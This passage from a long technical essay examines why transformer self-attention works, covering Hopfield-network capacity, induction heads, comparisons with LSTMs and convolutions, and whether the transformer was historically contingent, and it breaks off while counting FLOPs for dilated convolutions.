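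The intermediate vectors also have to hold a lot of information. In a 12-layer stack of width 2, the top layer reads only two vectors, and the more distant one summarizes 2,048 tokens. The lower layers compute that vector without access to the later text, so it has to contain anything that might matter for a later word. A recurrent state has the same problem. The essay on gwern.net gives pronouns and plurals as examples of information that has to be carried through several layers before it becomes relevant.

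Self-attention connects all positions within one layer and computes the weight for each pair from the content of both. Some other designs do only one of these things. MLP-Mixer connects all positions within one layer, but its learned weights are the same for every input. Dynamic convolutions compute their weights from the input, but only within a small window. Because self-attention applies the same matrices at every distance, a match it learns between neighbouring words can also work between words hundreds of tokens apart.

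### A worked lookup

In a hypothetical example, a model has processed "The keys to the cabinet" and must predict whether "is" or "are" comes next. One head has learned to find the subject of the sentence. Its queries and keys have four entries, and its values have two, one for plural and one for singular. At the last word, "cabinet", the query is (2, 2, 0, 0). The numbers are invented, and the table leaves out both instances of "the".

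| Token | Key | Query · key | Score, after division by √4 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keys | (3, 1, 0, 0) | 8 | 4 | 54.6 | 0.94 | (1, 0) |
| cabinet | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.05 | (0, 1) |
| to | (0, 0, 1, 3) | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.02 | (0, 0) |

The softmax divides each exponential by their sum, 58.3. The weighted average of the values is (0.94, 0.05), which is mostly plural, and later layers can use it to raise the probability of "are". The singular noun "cabinet" is nearer but contributes little.

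The weight on "keys" depends on the number of other tokens but not on how far away "keys" is. With 1,000 more tokens that each score 0, the weight would fall from 0.94 to 0.05. To keep it at 0.94, the score for "keys" would have to rise from 4 to about 9.7. The required score grows with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant tokens, so a head can stay selective in long texts if it gives the relevant token a high enough score.

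The same attention weights carry the error signal back during training. Early in training, an attention head spreads its weight roughly evenly, so each of 1,000 positions gets about a thousandth. The signal to any one position is then weak, but it shrinks in inverse proportion to the length of the text, while in a simple recurrent network it can shrink exponentially. Once the head starts to favour the right position, the signal to that position grows.

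### Attention as an associative memory

This kind of memory, which retrieves items by their similarity to a cue rather than by their location, is called content-addressed. The Hopfield network has been a standard neural network model of such a memory since 1982. It stores a set of patterns and, given an incomplete or noisy cue, updates the cue repeatedly until it settles on a stored pattern. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020) showed in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* that one update of a modern version of the network is the same operation as attention.

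The original network can store only about $0.138d$ patterns of $d$ entries if one tolerates small errors, or around 9 patterns of length 64. Beyond that, the patterns interfere with each other. The limit comes from the network's energy function, which falls as the cue gets closer to a stored pattern. This function adds up the squared overlaps between the cue and all patterns, so many weak overlaps can outweigh one strong match. In 2016, Krotov and Hopfield replaced the square with a higher power $n$, which raised the capacity to the order of $d^{n-1}$. Demircigil and colleagues later used an exponential, which raised it to $2^{d/2}$ for patterns with two-valued entries.

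Ramsauer and colleagues extended the exponential version to patterns of real numbers. If the columns of a matrix $X$ are the stored patterns and $\xi$ is the cue, their update is

$$\xi^{\text{new}}=X\,\mathrm{softmax}(\beta X^{T}\xi)$$

The number $\beta$ sets how sharply the weights concentrate on the best match. If the patterns are keys, the cue is a query and $\beta=1/\sqrt{d_k}$, the softmax gives exactly the attention weights. Attention uses these weights to average the values, while the Hopfield network uses them to average the patterns. A full Hopfield network repeats the update, but an attention layer performs it only once. According to their proofs, one update is usually enough if the matching pattern is well separated from the rest. The retrieval error then falls exponentially as the gap widens between the pattern's overlap with itself and its largest overlap with any other pattern.

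Their capacity theorem says that the number of random patterns such a network can store grows exponentially with the pattern length $d$, at least as fast as $c^{(d-1)/4}$ for a constant $c$ above 1. For $\beta=1$, fairly large patterns and a failure probability of 0.001, the theorem guarantees storage of only 7 patterns of length 20, but about 1.7 million of length 64, the length of the keys in the 2017 transformer.

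A transformer, however, divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$, so $\beta$ is 1/8 at that length, and a rough calculation is more informative than the theorem. If the keys have random entries with variance 1 and the query is identical to one of them, the match scores about 8 and the other keys score around 0, give or take 1. The match gets 95% of the weight among 100 other keys and 64% among 1,000. These key counts are far above the 9 patterns of the original Hopfield network but far below a million. Training can increase the match's weight by making the entries of the queries and keys larger.

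"Capacity" here is the number of stored items one query can distinguish. It doesn't measure compression, because a transformer keeps a separate key and value for every token. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) points out that the strict equivalence covers only a single head without learned projections. It also notes that the softmax prevents exact retrieval, because every pattern keeps some weight, and proposes sparse versions that avoid this.

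Attention can mathematically pick out a few positions in a text, but trained heads often do something else. Ramsauer and colleagues counted the fewest positions that together hold 90% of a BERT head's attention weight. Many heads in the lower layers spread that weight over more than half of the text. In the middle layers, many heads concentrated it on less than a thirty-second of the text, while others still averaged over a large part of it. Attention therefore has several uses besides picking out a few items, and other evidence is needed to show that this selection matters for prediction.

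### Induction heads

The best-understood lookup in trained language models is the induction head. It completes repeated sequences: if token A came before token B earlier in the text, and A appears again, it predicts B. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, studied it in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. One of their examples is the opening of the first Harry Potter book, where the name "Dursleys" consists of the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys". On the second mention, two heads in different layers work together:

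1. In an earlier layer, a head attends from each position to the one just before it and copies information about that token. The vector at the old "leys" now records that "urs" came before it.
2. When the text reaches "urs" again, a head in a later layer computes a query that matches positions preceded by "urs".
3. The key at the old "leys" matches, so that position gets most of the weight.
4. The value from that position raises the probability of "leys" as the next token.

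The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including ones that never occurred together in training, because the heads compare tokens within the text and don't rely on learned pairs. Olsson and colleagues could therefore define induction heads by a test in which they fed models a random sequence of tokens twice. A head qualified if, during the repeat, it attended to the token that had come next the first time and made that token more likely.

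They hypothesized more broadly that such heads account for most in-context learning, which they defined as the fall in loss from early to late tokens in a text. They followed 34 transformers through training. In models with at least two layers, induction heads appeared abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In the same period, the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that perplexity is a third lower at the 500th token. Predictions improved mainly for repeated sequences. As one would expect from induction heads, predictions got worse where a token that had appeared before was followed by a different one, as at the first "Mrs Potter" after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley".

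Models with a single layer never went through this change, because step 1 has to finish before step 2. To test whether this was the reason, Olsson and colleagues gave each head a key that mixes in the previous position's key:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+(1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. The mixture does what the first head did, so one layer should be enough. With this change, one-layer models did acquire in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads also eliminated almost all in-context learning.

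For large models, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports only correlations. It includes no experiments that removed heads from the full-scale models, and it had only about 15 training snapshots of the large ones. The paper also raises a more basic doubt, that the abrupt change during training may be when a model learns to make layers work together in general, which would produce induction heads and other abilities at once.

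Later experiments have narrowed the hypothesis. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate, such as naming a country's capital. Yin and Steinhardt identified function-vector heads by averaging each head's output over prompts for one task and inserting the average into prompts with shuffled answers. If the probability of the right answer rose, the head had encoded the task.

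In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights, accuracy on tasks with ten worked examples depended mainly on the function-vector heads. When those heads were kept, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion weights did about as little harm as removing random heads. The fall in loss from early to late tokens depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads in all but the smallest models, although the difference narrowed as models grew. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same split, and found that removing induction heads does more harm the later a token appears in the text.

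This weakens the claim that copying explains everything a transformer learns from context, but it weakens the direct-access view much less, because function-vector heads are attention heads too. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training, and that none changed in the other direction. They speculate that learning to copy helps a model learn the more abstract skill.

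Two further experiments support the role of induction heads in copying itself. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing these heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance on artificial sequences, while removing as many other heads had little effect. A model with 3 billion weights got much worse but stayed above chance. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) gave models a separate component for copying. With 1.7 billion weights, these models copied better than ordinary ones and developed only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. Ordinary transformers apparently develop many such heads because copying helps predict text and they have no other component for it.

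Even with a path of one layer, the lookup can be harder to learn in longer contexts. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified task and a modified transformer, and found that the training time before an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length. If that holds for ordinary models, doubling the context quadruples that time, which is a real drawback but a mild one compared with exponential decay.

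### Tests of the path-length argument

If short paths help a network learn distant connections, as the path-length argument holds, transformers should learn them best, networks with dilated or wide convolutions second best, and recurrent networks worst. In *Why Self-Attention?*, Tang, Müller and colleagues (2018) noted that nobody had tested this prediction, and compared an LSTM, the convolutional ConvS2S and a transformer on translation.

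The tests used pairs of translations that differ in one error. The agreement test paired a correct German translation of an English sentence with a copy in which the verb had the wrong number, for example "werden" instead of "wird" after a singular subject. A model passed if it gave the correct version a higher probability. The reported accuracy covers cases with more than 10 words between subject and verb. A second test used German nouns with several meanings. "Schlange", for example, can mean a snake or a queue, and the model had to prefer the translation that fitted the sentence.

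After publication, the researchers repeated both tests with models that were more alike in other respects. They gave the LSTM and the convolutional model the transformer's feed-forward layers, layer normalisation, multiple heads and repeated attention to the source. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

| Test | LSTM | Convolution | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant agreement, original models | 95.1 | 84.9 | 97.1 |
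| Distant agreement, matched models | 96.9 | 85.0 | 96.6 |
| Word meaning, German-English, original models | 84.0 | 82.3 | 90.3 |
| Word meaning, German-English, matched models | 88.1 | 87.2 | 89.1 |
| Word meaning, German-French, original models | 72.2 | 72.7 | 76.7 |
| Word meaning, German-French, matched models | 75.9 | 74.7 | 76.8 |

The prediction did not hold for agreement. The LSTM, with the longest path, did about as well as the transformer, and the convolutional model did much worse than both. Limited reach explains part of this. The convolutional decoder's eight layers of width 3 covered only 16 tokens, and accuracy rose to 91.3% when wider filters extended the span to 48. But the convolutional model also did worse than the LSTM at distances the convolutions could cover. It used no dilation, so the result is only weak evidence about dilated networks like ByteNet.

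The transformer seemed to have a clear advantage on word meaning, and Tang and colleagues concluded that it was better at extracting meaning from the source. But when the models were matched, its lead over the LSTM shrank from 6.3 points to 1.0 in German-English and from 4.5 to 0.9 in German-French, which makes that conclusion much weaker. Most of the original advantage came from parts that any of the three networks can use.

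The agreement test is an imperfect test of recurrent memory because all three translators could attend to the English source while writing the German verb. Even the LSTM had direct access to the English subject. An LSTM language model without attention allows a cleaner comparison with transformers, which Tran, Bisazza and Monz (2018) had already made in *The Importance of Being Recurrent for Modeling Hierarchical Structure*. They trained both kinds of model on English sentences and checked whether the models preferred the correct verb form.

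The LSTM did better throughout. Its lead grew as the subject and verb got farther apart, and as more of the nouns between them differed from the subject in number, like "cabinet" in "the keys to the cabinet". The result was similar when Tran and colleagues trained the networks only to predict whether the verb was singular or plural. Some heads in the transformer's upper layers often gave the subject the most weight, but they did so less often as the distance increased. So the transformer could reach the subject through a single layer but didn't use that path reliably. Tran and colleagues suggested that compressing the text into a single vector forces an LSTM to learn the text's structure.

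They also tested how well the networks could determine the relation between two artificial logical formulas, such as whether one implies the other. Networks trained on formulas of every length did about equally well. When the training formulas had at most 6 logical operators, the LSTM was more accurate on formulas with up to 12.

Tang and colleagues offered a less fundamental explanation for the agreement result. Tran and colleagues had used small transformers with two or four heads. In a translation experiment with similar settings and little data, a transformer scored 71.9% on distant agreement with two heads and 75.3% with eight, while the LSTM scored 77.7%. The extra heads therefore closed more than half of the gap. With one or two heads, a strong match nearby may outweigh the distant one, while additional heads can specialise in distant words.

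These results refute the simple version of the argument, that a shorter path always means better learning. They are weaker evidence against the argument for longer distances, because every test stayed within single sentences. Over 10 or 20 words, an LSTM with well-trained gates loses little of its signal, so a shorter path could not improve much. The tests did not cover distances of hundreds or thousands of tokens, where decay and limited memory should matter most.

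### What self-attention added to translation

The recurrent translation models of 2016 already had short paths from output to input, because their decoders could attend to any source word. Attention had brought large gains. Luong, Pham and Manning (2015) reported in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* that it added 5.0 BLEU to their recurrent system.

It is less clear why attention helped. *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (2017) found that recurrent models with attention received much larger gradient updates in the decoder during training than those without it. It concluded that attention acts more like a "weighted skip connection" for gradients than like a memory. As evidence, it cited models without attention that received a fixed summary of the source at every step and still performed badly. But those models would also perform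 badly if attention acted as a memory, because a fixed summary lacks the detail that attention can retrieve.

Self-attention could shorten only the remaining paths, those between words within the source sentence and within the translation. Domhan (2018) measured the benefit in *How Much Attention Do You Need?* by replacing a transformer's self-attention with LSTM layers or convolutions and leaving everything else unchanged. The scores are BLEU, averaged over three training runs.

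| Encoder | Decoder | English-German | Latvian-English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | Self-attention | 27.6 | 18.3 |
| Self-attention | LSTM | 27.4 | 18.4 |
| Self-attention | Convolution | 27.6 | 18.0 |
| LSTM | Self-attention | 27.2 | 17.8 |
| Convolution | Self-attention | 26.6 | 16.8 |
| LSTM | LSTM | 26.7 | 17.8 |
| Convolution | Convolution | 26.9 | 16.4 |
| Self-attention | None | 25.3 | 15.9 |

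Self-attention scored 0.9 BLEU higher than LSTM layers in English-German and 0.5 higher in Latvian-English. It scored 0.7 and 1.9 higher than convolutions. On a smaller set of English-German data, all three full versions scored within 0.3 BLEU of each other. Nearly all the benefit came from the encoder, where a word's meaning can depend on any other word in the sentence. In the decoder, an LSTM did just as well. A decoder with no sequence mixer, which had access only to the previous word and the source, lost just 2.3 BLEU in English-German and 2.4 in Latvian-English.

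Domhan also worked in the opposite direction, adding the transformer's parts to a plain LSTM translator. The plain version scored 23.8 BLEU in English-German, and the version with every part except self-attention scored 26.7. So the other parts closed about three-quarters of the gap to the transformer's 27.6. Much of that gain still came from lookup, since attending to the source after every decoder layer, instead of only once, added about 1.5 BLEU. Feed-forward layers added another 1.2. In *The Best of Both Worlds* (Chen, Firat and colleagues, 2018), an improved recurrent translator called RNMT+ outscored the transformer on both standard benchmarks, and hybrids of the two designs scored higher still.

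For translation, then, access by content mattered a great deal, but recurrent networks already had most of it. A language model such as GPT, by contrast, has no separate source sentence and can draw only on the text it is continuing. Its self-attention both mixes information within that text and looks up details from far back. Replacing self-attention with an LSTM or a convolution removes the model's only lookup, so the drop in quality could be much larger than the 0.5 to 1.9 BLEU in Domhan's translators, particularly in long texts that repeat names and phrases.

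## The view that the transformer was the first workable design among several

In June 2017, the month the transformer paper appeared, its co-authors Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez also published a competing design with François Chollet. *Depthwise Separable Convolutions for Neural Machine Translation* presented SliceNet, a convolutional translation model. On the view that the transformer was the first of several workable designs, large language models might be about as good today if SliceNet or an improved LSTM had received as much work as the transformer did.

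This view assumes that researchers could have reached the transformer, or an equally good design, through small changes to methods that existed in 2017. It also assumes that the transformer's later lead came more from the effort people put into it than from attention itself. The evidence for the first assumption is much stronger than the evidence about the second.

### Parts that already existed

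The weighted average in attention is older than neural translation. In 1964 Nadaraya and Watson independently proposed a way to estimate an unknown value at a point $x$ from known values $y_i$ at other points $x_i$:

$$\hat y(x)=\frac{\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,y_i}{\sum_i K(x,x_i)}$$

The kernel $K$ is large when two points are similar. Substituting a query for $x$, keys for the $x_i$, values for the $y_i$ and $\exp(q\cdot k/\sqrt{d_k})$ for $K$ gives the attention formula. The statistician Cosma Shalizi calls attention a kind of kernel smoothing in the online notebook *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"*, and adds that this does not diminish the engineering. Unlike the 1964 method, a transformer learns which vectors count as similar.

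Neural networks had most of the transformer's mechanism by 2015. *End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015) described a network that answered questions about short stories. It turned each sentence into two vectors, one for matching and one for retrieval, and turned the question into a third. It took a softmax over the dot products of the question vector with the matching vectors, used the results as weights to average the retrieval vectors, and added that average to the question vector before searching again. In today's terms, it had queries, keys, values and a residual connection. But queries came only from the question, so the story's sentences never attended to each other.

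*A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016) came closer. It presented a model that predicted whether one sentence follows from another by comparing every word of one with every word of the other, without recurrence or convolution. An extended version also applied attention within each sentence, with scores that depended on the content of both words and the distance between them. This raised accuracy on a standard test from 86.3% to 86.8%. The extended model had 582,000 weights, a fraction of the number in comparable LSTM models.

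Jakob Uszkoreit was one of the four people behind that model. Vaswani and colleagues credit him with proposing to replace recurrent networks with self-attention, and Shazeer with proposing scaled dot products, multiple heads and the position encoding. So the 2016 model shows that the transformer was a short step from earlier work, but it is not evidence that an unconnected group was about to take the same step.

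*A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding* (Lin, Feng and colleagues, 2017) is another precursor, although it still used an LSTM. It computed 30 different weighted averages of the LSTM's states for one sentence, much as a transformer layer uses several heads. The transformer also uses residual connections, which He, Zhang and colleagues introduced for image recognition in 2015, and layer normalisation, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton introduced in 2016, in large part to stabilise recurrent networks.

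The remaining steps were to let every position attend to every other position in every layer, and to remove recurrence from a model that both reads and writes text. Vaswani and colleagues claim only that, to their knowledge, theirs was the first such model to rely entirely on self-attention.

### Fast weights and the recurrence inside attention

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a mechanism related to attention in 1991, and the journal version, *Learning to Control Fast-Weight Memories*, followed in 1992. In his design, one network changes the weights of another as the input arrives, whereas an ordinary recurrent network's weights stay fixed after training. In one version, the first network produces two vectors at each step, and their outer product (the matrix formed by multiplying each entry of one by each entry of the other) gives the change in the second network's weights. The two vectors act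 as a key and a value.

The connection to transformers emerges when one removes the softmax. With a causal mask, attention computes

$$y_t=\frac{\sum_{s\le t}\kappa(q_t,k_s)\,v_s}{\sum_{s\le t}\kappa(q_t,k_s)},\qquad \kappa(q,k)=\exp\!\left(\frac{q\cdot k}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Each new query has to meet every old key inside the exponential, so the model must keep all the keys. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, replaced the exponential with a plain product $\phi(q)\cdot\phi(k)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed function that makes all entries positive. The query no longer depends on $s$ and can move outside the sums:

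$$y_t=\frac{\left(\sum_{s\le t}v_s\,\phi(k_s)^{T}\right)\phi(q_t)}{\left(\sum_{s\le t}\phi(k_s)\right)\cdot\phi(q_t)}$$

Each sum gains one term per token, so a program can update it instead of computing it again:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+v_t\,\phi(k_t)^{T},\qquad z_t=z_{t-1}+\phi(k_t),\qquad y_t=\frac{S_t\,\phi(q_t)}{z_t\cdot\phi(q_t)}$$

This is a linear recurrence whose state is the matrix $S$ and the vector $z$. With keys and values of length 64, the state holds 4,160 numbers however long the text is. Ordinary attention stores 128 numbers per token for the same head, so it passes that size after 32 tokens. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) pointed out in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* that the update of $S$ is the outer-product rule of 1991. The two methods are the same apart from the division by $z_t\cdot\phi(q_t)$.

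A small example shows what the fixed size costs. Suppose two tokens have the transformed keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the values 5 and 2. Then $S$ is (5, 2), $z$ is (1, 1), and the query (1, 0) returns exactly 5. Now add a third token with key (0.6, 0.8) and value 10. $S$ becomes (11, 10), $z$ becomes (1.6, 1.8), and the same query returns 11/1.6, or about 6.9. Keys of length 2 leave room for only two that do not overlap. Schlag and colleagues therefore changed the rule so that the model first looks up what it has stored under a key and then corrects it:

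$$S_t=S_{t-1}+\beta_t\left(v_t-S_{t-1}\phi(k_t)\right)\phi(k_t)^{T}$$

Here $\beta_t$ is the strength of the correction. DeltaNet, one of the linear networks that can track a changing state, uses this rule.

No $\phi$ with finitely many entries reproduces the softmax exactly, because the series $e^x=1+x+x^2/2+\dots$ contains every power of the dot product. *Attention as an RNN* (Feng, Tung and colleagues, 2024) instead treats ordinary attention as a recurrent network that produces a single output from many inputs. For one fixed query, this needs little memory, only a running numerator and denominator. But a transformer uses a new query at every position, and each one needs the old keys again.

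The algebra partly supports the contingency view, because attention and recurrence belong to one family, and a researcher who started from recurrent networks could have arrived at something close to a transformer. But the members of that family do not necessarily work equally well. In a speech recognition test, Katharopoulos and colleagues measured an error rate of 5.1% with ordinary attention, 8.1% with the linear version and 10.9% with a bidirectional LSTM. Removing the softmax therefore lost about half of attention's improvement over the LSTM. Fast weights also existed for 26 years before the transformer without becoming a standard method for text, which suggests that the idea either needed better hardware or was less obvious than the algebra makes it look.

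### A reconstruction from n-grams

*You Could’ve Invented Transformers*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, describes the real discovery as a matter of enormous trial and error. For teaching purposes, the essay proposes an imaginary history in which each design repairs a fault in the one before:

1. An n-gram model counts short word sequences, but it has no good estimate for sequences it has never met.
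2. Word vectors let similar words share evidence, so that "the queen spoke" helps to predict "the king spoke".
3. A neural network reads a window of word vectors. If it uses the same weights wherever the window lies, it becomes a convolution.
4. Dilation widens the window, though paths stay long.
5. MLP-Mixer shortens the paths to one layer but keeps its weights fixed.
6. Dynamic convolutions let the weights vary with the text.
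7. Attention does so across the whole text, with queries and keys.

Position encodings and multiple heads complete the design. Branwen calls the move from dynamic convolutions to attention "the single trickiest step", and the formula for a dynamic convolution helps to explain the difficulty:

$$y_t=\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\mathrm{softmax}(Wx_t)_j\;x_{t-j}$$

The weights depend on the current token $x_t$ but not on the tokens it reads. At "cabinet", in "The keys to the cabinet", such a layer can select the token three positions back, but it cannot select the subject regardless of its position. For that, the weight has to depend on both tokens, and the formula does not suggest that each token should produce a query and a separate key. Branwen proposes an indirect route that starts with "hard" attention, in which the model picks out individual tokens and learns from trial and error, and then softens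 the choice into an average.

The reconstruction has an obvious weakness as evidence about 2017, because two of its steps, dynamic convolutions and MLP-Mixer, appeared in 2019 and 2021. By then researchers knew what the transformer could do and were asking how much of it they could remove. The essay also concedes that small experiments would not have revealed induction heads or learning from examples in a prompt.

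The real history supports the contingency view better than the imagined one. Translation researchers had taken the hardest step in 2014, when Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio had a decoder score every source word against its own state. By 2017 every leading translation system used weights that depended on both the decoder's state and the source word, and the only remaining step was to apply such weights between the words of a single sentence.

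### Hardware, software and tuning

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, gave the contingency view its best-known form in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). An idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker's main example is deep learning. Researchers had the central methods by the late 1980s but waited about two decades for suitable chips, which came from the video game industry. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another group matched it with two processor cores and four GPUs.

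Hardware influenced at least one detail of the transformer's design. Bahdanau's attention scored each pair of vectors with a small neural network, which worked better than a plain dot product for long keys. Vaswani and colleagues chose the dot product because fast matrix multiplication code made it much quicker and let it use less memory. They divided it by $\sqrt{d_k}$ to improve its performance with long keys. With different chips, they might well have kept Bahdanau's method.

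"Attention Is All You Need" also notes that a separable convolution, which mixes positions and features in two separate steps, needs $O(knd+nd^2)$ operations. If the filter is as wide as the sentence, so that $k=n$, this complexity equals that of self-attention plus a feed-forward layer. Such a convolution also connects any two positions in one layer and computes all positions in parallel. It therefore matches the transformer's layers on every criterion in the 2017 comparison. However, its weights do not depend on content, a property the comparison did not include.

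Convolutional networks had been highly successful on GPUs since 2012, so hardware alone cannot explain why transformers replaced them. Those who think the transformer was just the first workable design among several must argue instead that the leading design attracts tuning and software that its rivals never get.

Tuning can greatly improve a model's results. In 2014, Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals reached a perplexity of 78.4 on Penn Treebank with a large LSTM. In 2017, Merity, Keskar and Socher reached 57.3 with a smaller one in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*. Both models used the same recurrence, and the gain came mostly from better training methods and better ways to prevent overfitting. Few architecture changes have improved results as much. However, Penn Treebank has only about a million words, and overfitting is a much smaller problem for models trained on billions.

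Improvements to an architecture also transfer poorly between code bases. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) tested dozens of proposed changes to the transformer in one code base. Most brought no meaningful gain, and those that helped were mostly minor changes or had been developed in that same code base. If even transformer variants depend this much on their implementation, a recurrent or convolutional model that uses settings chosen for a transformer is at a disadvantage.

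Stephen Merity, one of the three researchers behind the 57.3 result, set out in 2019 to show that the field could have developed differently. *Language Modeling on One GPU* describes a recurrent network with a single attention head that nearly matched the best models of the time after less than 24 hours of training on one GPU. This is good evidence that a language model did not need the whole transformer, but since the network still used some attention, it is poor evidence that attention was dispensable.

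The hardware argument and the tuning argument lead to different predictions. If hardware explains the transformer's lead, that lead should shrink when models are compared at equal FLOPs instead of equal training time, since a chip affects how fast the operations run and not what the model learns from them. If tuning explains it, the lead should shrink once rival designs get an equally thorough search for good settings. In Domhan's translation experiments, an LSTM closed most of the gap when given the transformer's other parts, which points toward the tuning argument. Neither argument gives an obvious reason for the lead to grow with model size, so a growing lead at equal FLOPs and with equal tuning would be evidence for attention itself.

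### What would have happened without the transformer

Critics of the contingency view argue that if nobody had invented the transformer, the field would have levelled off, as maturing technologies often do. In their account, OpenAI would have built its first GPT from recurrent layers, spent perhaps ten million dollars on a much larger version, and found that the extra compute improved it little. They think this is easy to see, because no improved recurrent network took over, even though anyone who found one would have gained enormously.

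The premise that recurrent models had stopped improving with scale is open to doubt and depends on measurements at equal compute. In January 2017, in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues placed up to 137 billion weights between LSTM layers and used only a small part of them for each token. Predictions kept improving up to about half that size.

A more basic reply is that researchers had little reason to improve LSTMs after 2017, so the lack of a recurrent successor is weak evidence of what they would have found without the transformer. The years before 2017 provide better evidence, because many capable people were then trying to improve recurrent and convolutional models. They made progress with ByteNet, ConvS2S and the QRNN, but none of these displaced the LSTM.

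The answer also depends on which development one imagines never happened. Without soft attention, the field would have been very different, but attention was already standard in translation by 2016. It is hard to believe that researchers would have used attention between sentences for years without trying it within one, since Parikh and colleagues had already tried it. Most plausibly, another group would have combined much the same parts a year or two later, and the architecture would have the same place today even without the 2017 paper.

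This disagreement is part of a wider one about technical progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's view that most inventions have slightly worse predecessors and that progress will be gradual. In the same discussion, Matthew Barnett noted that the GPT models mostly continued an existing trend in perplexity on Penn Treebank. Branwen answered that a trend is a series of S-shaped curves, one for each approach, and "if the next sigmoid doesn't show up, progress doesn't happen". Christiano and Branwen can both be right about the transformer. In translation it had close predecessors and close rivals, as Christiano would expect, and we cannot tell from a smooth trend whether another approach would have continued it.

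François Chollet, the co-creator of SliceNet, went further in 2024, arguing that architecture is not fundamentally important in deep learning and that the data matter more. He took as proof the many recent architectures from different directions that roughly match transformers. But their designers had seven years of experience with transformers to draw on, including normalisation and training settings, and a clear target to match. Their success shows that alternatives exist, but not that someone could have built them in 2017.

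Aidan Gomez, one of the transformer's authors, said at Nvidia's developer conference in March 2024 that the world needs something better. Llion Jones, another author, said on the same panel that a replacement has been slow to come because it has to be clearly better, and people will not switch for a slight improvement. This is the tuning argument, made by someone with no motive to belittle the transformer. However, room for improvement now does not show that the transformer had an equal in 2017.

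### Three meanings of "necessary"

Much of this dispute comes from ambiguity about what is being called "necessary". It can be the exact 2017 transformer block, some form of lookup by content, or only a sequence mixer that trains in parallel.

| What large language models needed | Designs this excludes | Finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The exact block of 2017 | Every other design, including altered transformers | An altered block does as well at equal compute |
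| Some lookup by content | Convolutions with fixed weights, and LSTMs without attention | A model without such lookup keeps up as compute grows |
| Some mixer that trains in parallel | The LSTM | An LSTM reaches the same loss in the same time on the same chips |

The claim that only the exact original block works is false. GPT dropped the encoder and replaced the sine and cosine position encodings with learned vectors, and GPT-2 moved the layer normalisation, all without harm. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Shazeer improved the feed-forward layer, offered no explanation, and attributed the success to "divine benevolence". Even the transformer's designers adjust the block by trial and error, so it is unlikely to be the only arrangement that works.

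The claim in serious dispute is that lookup by content is indispensable. Sceptics point out that comparing positions takes up a smaller share of a transformer's arithmetic as models grow. The GPT-3 models used texts of 2,048 tokens, with vectors of 768 numbers in the smallest model and 12,288 in the largest. If every layer used full attention, the share of arithmetic that grows with the square of the text's length would fall from 31% in the smallest model to 3% in the largest. But lookup can be indispensable even if it takes little arithmetic, and the near-rivals from before 2020, such as Merity's network and the hybrid translators, all kept some attention.

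Linear attention further complicates the claim because it retrieves by content, but from a fixed-size matrix in which stored items interfere with each other. If it proved good enough, a model would need lookup by content but would not need to store a separate key and value for every token.

The strong form of this view holds that a successful design needed only to train in parallel. One test is to give dilated convolutions the transformer's other parts, tune each design separately, and compare their losses at equal FLOPs. A comparison with recurrent networks has to cover several model sizes, because tuning could explain a constant lead but probably not a growing one. Measuring recall at different state sizes would show whether approximate lookup is enough, especially for tokens that repeat something from far back in the text. Companies that now train large models have good software for several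 kinds of layer, so their designs can show how much attention they keep when they are free to remove it.

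## Dilated convolutions against attention at equal compute

Dilated convolutions train in parallel and connect distant tokens through few layers, but they cannot look up tokens by content. Comparing them with attention at equal compute therefore tests whether a language model needs this ability.

### Counting the operations

Multiplying $n$ vectors of length $d$ by a $d\times d$ matrix takes $2nd^2$ FLOPs, one multiplication and one addition for each entry of the matrix and each vector. A self-attention layer does this four times, for the queries, the keys, the values and the projection that joins the heads. Comparing every query with every key takes another $2n^2d$ FLOPs, and averaging the values takes the same again:

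$$F_{\text{attention}}=8nd^2+4n^2d$$

An ordinary convolution of width $k$ multiplies $k$ inputs by $k$ different matrices at each position, which takes $2knd^2$ FLOPs. One such layer connects only $k$ positions. Connecting all $n$ takes $\log_k n$ layers with dilations of 1, $k$, $k^2$ and so on:

$$F_{\text{dilated}}=2knd^2\log_k n$$

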